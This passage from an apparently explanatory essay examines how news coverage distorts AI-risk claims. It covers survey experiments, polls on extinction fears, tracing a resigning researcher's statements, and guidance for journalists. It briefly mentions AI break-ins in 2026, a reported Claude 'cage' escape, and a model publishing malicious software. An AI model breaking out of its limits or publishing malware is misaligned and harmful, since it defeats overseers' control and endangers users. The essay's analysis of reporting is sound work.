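| | 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3, from 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2, from 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
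| | 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2, from 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The five headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The change was modest, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but quick for so few headlines.

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose slightly, and most of these rises could be due to chance. The seventh, in Study 2, fell by 0.42, which only just missed significance after the correction. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce this fall. But half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the experiments can't rule out a distraction effect in Britain.

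The title's claim, "do not distract", is therefore stronger than the result. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

They also report that people were "much more concerned" about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. None of these questions measured worry. A person may think a burglary is much more likely than a house fire and still worry more about the fire.

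The University of Zurich's press release changed the finding again. Its title, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, omits whose opinion this is, so it reads as a scientific judgment about the risks themselves. The first sentence attributes the view to "most people generally", although the participants were survey-website volunteers in two countries. The release describes the experiments accurately but leaves out the near-significant fall in Study 2.

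Critics who talk about distraction often mean that institutions get distracted, which these experiments can't test. A survey respondent can give deepfakes a nine and extinction an eight, because a high rating for one doesn't limit the rating for the other. But a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon, or an editor with one front page, has to choose. Testing for this kind of distraction would mean looking at hearings, research grants and laws. California's preference for deepfake laws over a catastrophic-risk law in 2024 is a small piece of evidence against it.

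### Which messages make people act

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. The researchers believe that extinction is a real danger, and their paper is openly about how to mobilize people. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public involved in reducing AI risks.

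A survey on October 20 and 21, 2025, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call everything important.

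Jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest score overall.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public, but their method can't show that. It only ranks messages against one another, and the lowest-ranked message may still engage people. To find out whether the extinction messages worked at all, they would have needed to include a group that saw no message, as Hoes and Gilardi did, and then compare how many people in each group signed a petition.

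With three messages per theme, a single bad one can lower the average considerably. The mental health theme would have scored about zero without the very poor result for one line, which called AI "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

The abstract also overstates the result. It calls existential risk the "lowest-performing theme across all demographics", but the paper later reports that it ranked last or second-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

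Their interest in the outcome is hard to judge. They were advising other campaigners to stop leading with extinction, which many people who share their fears don't want to hear. But they had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, and they present the message test as validation of those findings. They take their psychological explanations, such as people's reluctance to think about death, from research on other subjects, and concede that nobody has tested these explanations on AI.

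The fieldwork is also more than a year old and predates the AI break-ins of summer 2026 and Coxon's resignation. Messages about extinction might do better now.

### From "somewhat concerned" to "terrified"

At the end of September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This included 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

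It takes only a few small changes to turn this into a much stronger claim. The last two rows of the table are invented.

| Wording | What changed |
|---|---|
| 38% are very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | The poll's result |
| 73% are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | The two answers become one |
| Almost three in four fear that AI could threaten human survival | "Concerned" becomes "fear", and "future" and "potentially" disappear |
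| Three in four believe that AI will threaten human survival | A fear becomes a belief, and "could" becomes "will" |
| Three in four believe that AI will end humanity | A threat becomes the end |

The second row is close to Quinnipiac's headline. The third almost matches the International Business Times headline, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), which keeps the important word "could". The last row describes an opinion the poll didn't ask about. A parent may be somewhat concerned that a child could fall off a bicycle without believing that it will happen, let alone that the fall will be fatal.

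When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of those concerned about survival may be thinking of a terrorist using AI, so it would also be wrong to report that "three in four Americans fear rogue AI".

Headlines about other September polls described Americans' views in different terms. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported fear. On the same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a perceived risk, which the line beneath the headline described as "moderate". A person can see a moderate risk in something without being afraid of it. Two days later, Landymore (2026) used the strongest wording of the three in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, a Futurism article about a Politico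 poll. According to the page's summary, most Americans accept the claim that AI could destroy humanity, but believing this is possible is different from being terrified.

Readers can also connect a poll to extinction when the pollster did not. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults. The survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but the summary doesn't mention extinction.

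The news agency's own story, by Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, gives the 64% figure and right after it describes the risk that powerful models could "evade human control and hurt humanity". This is useful background, but a hurried reader might take it as the reason for people's answers. The reporters guard against that by quoting a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry about AI is losing his job. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) ran the same story and added "8 in 10 want it kept under human control" to the headline. This is a fair summary, although people can want human control of AI for many reasons besides survival.

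Reports of polls on what to do about AI can drop conditions, just as reports of the open letters can. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". Without that condition, the second result becomes "30% want to stop AI". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summed up its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it", which is probably true of most Americans but not all.

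### Did September's coverage change people's minds?

The figures below show the share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast in polls taken before and after Coxon's resignation.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% |

The last row can't safely be compared with the first row or the one just before it, because the pollsters used different wording and different answer options. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), for instance, 16% said they were not sure. Comparing the last row with the first would suggest that a month of headlines about extinction changed nothing, while comparing it with the row just before it would suggest that the headlines reassured people.

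A better comparison uses the same question from the same pollster. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". The March release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had already reported that views were souring. So this answer hardly changed over six months that included the break-ins and Coxon's thread. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about whether chatbots are useful.

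According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. The rise among liberals could have come at any time between those years.

Other polls show a gap between the parties too. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap may be growing. In an earlier poll, from the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. When AP-NORC asked a similar question in September, the figures were 76% and 54%.

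Conservatives did not become more worried about extinction, although right-wing outlets gave the subject a slightly larger share of their coverage between 2022 and 2024. This is weak evidence against the idea that coverage simply makes its audience more worried, because nobody measured what these respondents read. Republicans may also have been following President Trump, who dismissed the warnings in September, rather than the news.

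None of this before-and-after data isolates the effect of coverage. The same weeks brought new AI models, a chief executive's call for a slowdown and an election campaign, all of which could also have changed people's level of concern. Suppose concern rose by ten points among people who had read about Coxon and by eight among people who had not. Something else would account for eight of the ten points, and reading about him for at most two. Even those two would be doubtful, because people who choose to read about a warning may already be growing more worried. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read, as Hoes and Gilardi did, but their results describe the immediate effect of five headlines in 2024, not the effect of a month of headlines.

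## How to check a secondhand claim against its source

Anyone who doubts a headline about AI can look up the claim behind it. With Jacob Coxon's thread this takes a few minutes. Other claims take longer, and some have no original that anybody can find. The procedure is the same for all of them:

1. Write down the claim exactly, including who is supposed to have made it and when. A half-remembered claim is easy to "confirm" with something similar.
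2. Find the earliest version, by following links backward or by searching for a few distinctive words and looking at the dates.
3. Open the original and read what comes before and after the quotation.
4. Compare the retelling with the original on the six points: whose belief it is, what event, how likely, by when, on what conditions and on what basis.
5. Look for corrections, replies and anything the speaker said later.
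6. Decide separately whether the source was in a position to know. A reporter can quote a mistaken person perfectly.
7. Note what remains unverified, and repeat the claim no more confidently than that allows.

The most widely linked version of a claim isn't always the earliest. According to paddo, a Wall Street Journal exclusive quoting Coxon came out 18 minutes before his thread. A reader who can't find one of his remarks in the thread should therefore check the Journal article before concluding that a reporter invented it.

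Searching for a few words works better than searching for a whole passage, because writers often join separate quotations. In Fortune, Forlini quoted Coxon's line about "the people building AI" and then the opening of Coxon's thread, as if Coxon had written them in that order. The two quotations come from different posts, and the opening came first. The change does no harm here, but if the second quotation had begun with "That is why", readers could have taken the first quotation as the reason for it.

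Tracing a claim back one link at a time also shows where an error came in. The Chinese article on Huxiu that moved Coxon's deadline to the end of the century was a translation of Duncan's English essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). The essay has "by the end of the decade", so the mistake happened in translation.

Replies need checking as much as the claims they answer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports Anthropic's reply that it had never claimed this. A company can deny something its chief executive said, so the next step is to find Amodei's own words.

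Huang also dismissed the idea that AI will destroy "half of the American jobs". According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs within five years, which is far fewer. Huang didn't name anyone, so he may have been answering someone else.

### How long did Coxon work at Anthropic?

Coxon wrote that he had spent "the last three years" doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". He didn't say how much of that time he spent at each company, and a hurried reader could think he meant three years at each. Critics questioned the part about Anthropic because a newcomer knows less about what colleagues believe.

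The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that he had worked at the company for four months. That fits his statement that he left two months before his shares vested, since employees have to stay six months for that. But all these figures come from Coxon himself.

Tenbarge wrote three days later that Coxon had "reportedly" worked there for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)", and linked to a post on X by the technology writer Ed Zitron. Someone retelling this could easily drop the words in parentheses, which would make Tenbarge's account contradict Coxon's instead of nearly allowing for it.

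Paddo's account contradicts itself. Paddo writes "Four months, not three years, at Anthropic", and then that Coxon joined in July 2026, a date credited to the Daily Caller, a conservative news site. Coxon resigned on September 8, so if he joined in July, he had been there for between five and a half and ten weeks. Four months would put his arrival in early May. The July date therefore supports the critics who say six weeks, but paddo mentions them in the next sentence as if they disagreed with it.

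A search did not find the Daily Caller article. A start date from Anthropic or an employment contract would settle the question, but none of these accounts cites either. Four months has the best support because it comes from Coxon, a named source who must know how long he worked there. He has a reason to prefer a longer figure, but Anthropic could easily have embarrassed him if he had made it up. An accurate sentence would be "Coxon says he worked at Anthropic for four months, and some critics say it was closer to six weeks."

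On either figure, Coxon spent most of the three years at OpenAI, so he was well placed to describe what people there believed, but less so for Anthropic. Evan Hubinger is a better witness to opinion at Anthropic, and paddo reasonably concludes that confirmation from colleagues matters more than how long Coxon stayed. The dispute has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### When many reports count as one

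The detail about Coxon's shares appeared in several places within a week. In *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, an article in India's Free Press Journal, Kanchwala (2026) attributes it to Coxon's interview with Axios. Duncan links to the same interview, so all three reports have only one source, Coxon. The wording also changed slightly in the copying. Axios wrote "equity" and "stock", while the Free Press Journal's page description has "stock options", a particular kind of equity that Axios didn't mention.

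A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks that a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A news report then appears, of a kind that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Multiplying 1 to 4 by four gives 4 to 4, so the claim is now as likely to be true as false. Each further report multiplies the odds by four again if it is independent of the others.

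| Independent reports | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 5 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

Five copies of one report still give only 50%, because other outlets will copy the first report whether or not the claim is true.

Whether a source is independent also depends on what the reader wants to know. If another newspaper had called Coxon and he had repeated "four months", that would have confirmed that Axios quoted him correctly, but not that he was right. To check whether he was right, the newspaper would have had to call Anthropic.

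Similarly, Hubinger's reply is a separate source for what people at Anthropic believe, because he can report his own opinion. As evidence that AI is dangerous, his opinion and Coxon's are much less independent. They worked at the same company, where staff read many of the same papers and talk to one another. If their shared reasoning has a flaw, both of them have probably missed it.

Phrases such as "told Axios" are the easiest sign that an article copied another outlet's reporting. Shared mistakes are another sign, since two reporters who did their own work are unlikely to misspell the same name or drop the same word from a quotation.

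### Did Jensen Huang call the thread "outlandish"?

Paddo found no original source for the "outlandish" quotation, and neither did four web searches and two news searches. The searches did turn up other remarks by Huang that suggest how such a quotation might have come about.

The closest is from July 23, when Axios (2026) published an hour-long interview in which Huang said the idea that AI will be "the end of humanity" was "complete nonsense". Coxon's thread appeared almost seven weeks later, so Huang can't have been talking about it. The day after the interview was published, the headline of TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) quoted a different word from it, "absurd". Huang may have used both words, or someone may have put quotation marks around a paraphrase.

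On September 10, two days after Coxon resigned, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) broadened cybersecurity to "AI fears" in its headline, but it also reprinted the July remark and identified it as from July.

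The headline of *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (Bolt, 2026), published a day later, continues with "As a 27-Year-Old's Resignation Terrifies the Public". The word "as" makes Huang's remark from July sound like a response to Coxon. The headline of *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) attributes yet another wording to Huang, that the worries are "made up".

So "outlandish" could be a paraphrase of "complete nonsense" that someone put in quotation marks and later gave a new date. This is a guess, and Huang could also have said "outlandish" in a video, a private meeting or a post that search engines don't show.

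A failed search is some evidence that a quotation is false, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a real one. Suppose a reader is undecided about a quotation attributed to Huang, and thinks a search would find a genuine remark by such a famous executive 70% of the time. After the search fails, the chance that he said it falls from 50% to about 23%. For an obscure engineer whose remarks a search would find only 20% of the time, it falls only to about 44%. Since there is still some chance that Huang said it, "I couldn't find an original" is accurate, but "Huang never said it" is too strong.

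A writer can report Huang's opinion without the doubtful quotation, because his on-the-record statements are at least as strong. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he said predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years are irresponsible and not based on science. He also told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero.

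Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reported that remark before the full interview had aired and told readers that the article relied on an excerpt, which is a good example of stating what is unverified. Dina also recalled that President Trump had phoned Huang onstage at a conference to call AI fears a hoax, and that Huang had not adopted the word. A reporter who wrote that Huang called the fears a hoax would be attributing Trump's word to Huang.

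But the headline on Dina's page omits the year, saying that Huang "puts the risk at 0%". The year matters because someone can be certain that the world will survive until 2030 but unsure about 2060. According to the article, his advice to go as fast as possible is also the opposite of his earlier view that companies should pause or pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two are compatible if Huang thinks that no company is out of control. A reader could check the rest of the interview to see whether he does.

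### Can people learn to do this?

Much of this advice is based on lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to find out what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019) described the habit in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, after watching ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites.

In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the profession's main body, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from the academy over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and judged its design, references and tone, all of which the site's owner controls. The fact-checkers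 opened new tabs almost at once and looked up who ran the site.

Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, turned similar habits into a method called SIFT. The letters stand for *stop*, *investigate the source*, *find better coverage*, and *trace claims, quotes and media to the original context*. SIFT is faster than a full comparison and is often enough. For example, a reader who got only as far as investigating the source would learn that Huang sells chips to AI companies.

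Several studies have tested whether teaching these habits works. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues studied 499 high-school students in one school district. Students who had six 50-minute lessons improved more at judging websites than those who had their usual classes.

Briefer teaching has smaller and less consistent effects. *Lateral Reading and Monetary Incentives to Spot Disinformation About Science* (Panizza and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with 5,387 people, some of whom saw a pop-up recommending fact-checkers' techniques. The pop-up made people use the techniques more, but improved their judgments only when they didn't already know the source. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a list of tips that Facebook had given its users. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5%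 in the United States and 17.5% in a well-educated Indian sample, but had no clear effect in rural India. They also made people slightly more doubtful of the true headlines.

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Guanxiong Huang, Wufan Jia and Wenting Yu, 2024) reviewed 49 experiments. Training improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) and reduced their belief in false claims by 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person was better at telling true from false than about 78% of untrained people, and more resistant to false claims than about 61%. The review combined many kinds of training, so these figures don't describe lateral reading in particular.

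Searching for information about a false article can also make people more likely to believe it. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett and colleagues, 2024) found that encouraging people to search raised this likelihood by about 19%. The effect was strongest among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. People who pasted in the article's own headline got such results more often, and they may have counted copies of the article as confirmation.

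In these trials, people had to tell true claims from false ones or good sources from bad ones. The trials did not test whether people noticed that "could" had become "will", or that one researcher's estimate had become a company's. There is good evidence that people can learn to investigate a source. It is reasonable to expect that they can also learn to compare a retelling with its original, but this is not known.

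### When the original isn't enough

The original may itself be incomplete. An article based on an hour-long interview prints perhaps a few minutes of it, and an excerpt from a television interview may omit the question. A full recording is better if one exists. Originals can also be behind a paywall. Tenbarge's newsletter about Coxon requires a subscription after the first few paragraphs. A reader who can't pay for an article can look for a library copy or other writers who quote it at length, but shouldn't guess at the rest from the headline.

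Speakers often have a stake in the claims they make. Axios pointed out that Huang can sell more chips if AI grows and governments restrict it less. It also quoted Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, who said that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also a genuine optimist.

Knowing how to build AI may not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Deep learning became very good at reading scans, but ten years later hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton understood the software far better than most people, but his forecast also depended on what else radiologists do and on how hospitals change.

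Experts in other fields have similar trouble. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics. On average, the specialists did worse than simple statistical rules. AI researchers may do better on questions close to their work, such as what the next model will be able to do, but extinction is much further from anything they can test. Huang's 0% is also a forecast, and running a chip company does not make him an expert on extinction risk.

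Nobody has time to do all this for every headline, so it makes sense to focus on claims that a reader intends to repeat or that would change what they do. If a reader has only two minutes, it is probably best to open the original and check whose belief it is, because that changed most often in the retellings of Coxon's thread. A chatbot can help to find the original, but its summary is one more retelling. If an article neither links to a source nor names one, it is quickest not to pass the claim on.

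### Advice for journalists

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2022) read more than 50 news articles about AI and compiled *Eighteen Pitfalls to Beware of in AI Journalism*. The pitfalls include attributing agency to AI, treating company researchers as neutral parties, repeating publicity terms, making unjustified claims about future progress, and reporting performance figures without caveats. They also include presenting a system's limitations as something only "skeptics" believe.

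Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their list two months before ChatGPT was released, and they were mostly concerned with exaggerated claims about products, but much of the list also applies to extinction warnings. For example, the phrase "Claude broke out of its cage" implies an intention to escape that Anthropic's investigation did not find. An interviewer who accepts an executive's estimate of the probability of extinction without asking what it is based on treats an interested party as neutral.

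The advice about agency needs some updating because AI agents now carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. A reporter who avoided every active verb would struggle to describe a model that published malicious software. It is accurate to write that the model published it, but the reporter should add who gave the model the goal and who connected it to the internet.

In 2023, a Fast Company Middle East columnist offered simpler advice, telling tired colleagues to slow down, add context and be more skeptical. One example was a report that Japan had just given AI companies free use of copyrighted material. The story began with a blog post based on a machine translation of a parliamentary discussion, and the exemption was years old. A reporter could have caught the mistake without reading Japanese by looking up when the law had changed.

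Advice to be skeptical helps less when the source looks good. The story about the drone that killed its operator came from a respected society, and readers learned what was wrong with it only when the Air Force replied.

The six points are most useful to ask about during the interview. When someone says there is a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone, the reporter can ask what exactly has a 10% chance of happening, by when, and unless what happens. The reporter can also ask whether the estimate is the speaker's own or the company's, and how the speaker arrived at it. The answers may add only one sentence to the story.

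A reporter can put the uncertainty in the main verb, because the health-news trial found that separate caveats usually disappear. An old quotation should keep its date, as the July remark did in Axios. A link to the original lets readers check the rest. Before publication, someone should compare the headline, page description and browser title with the story.
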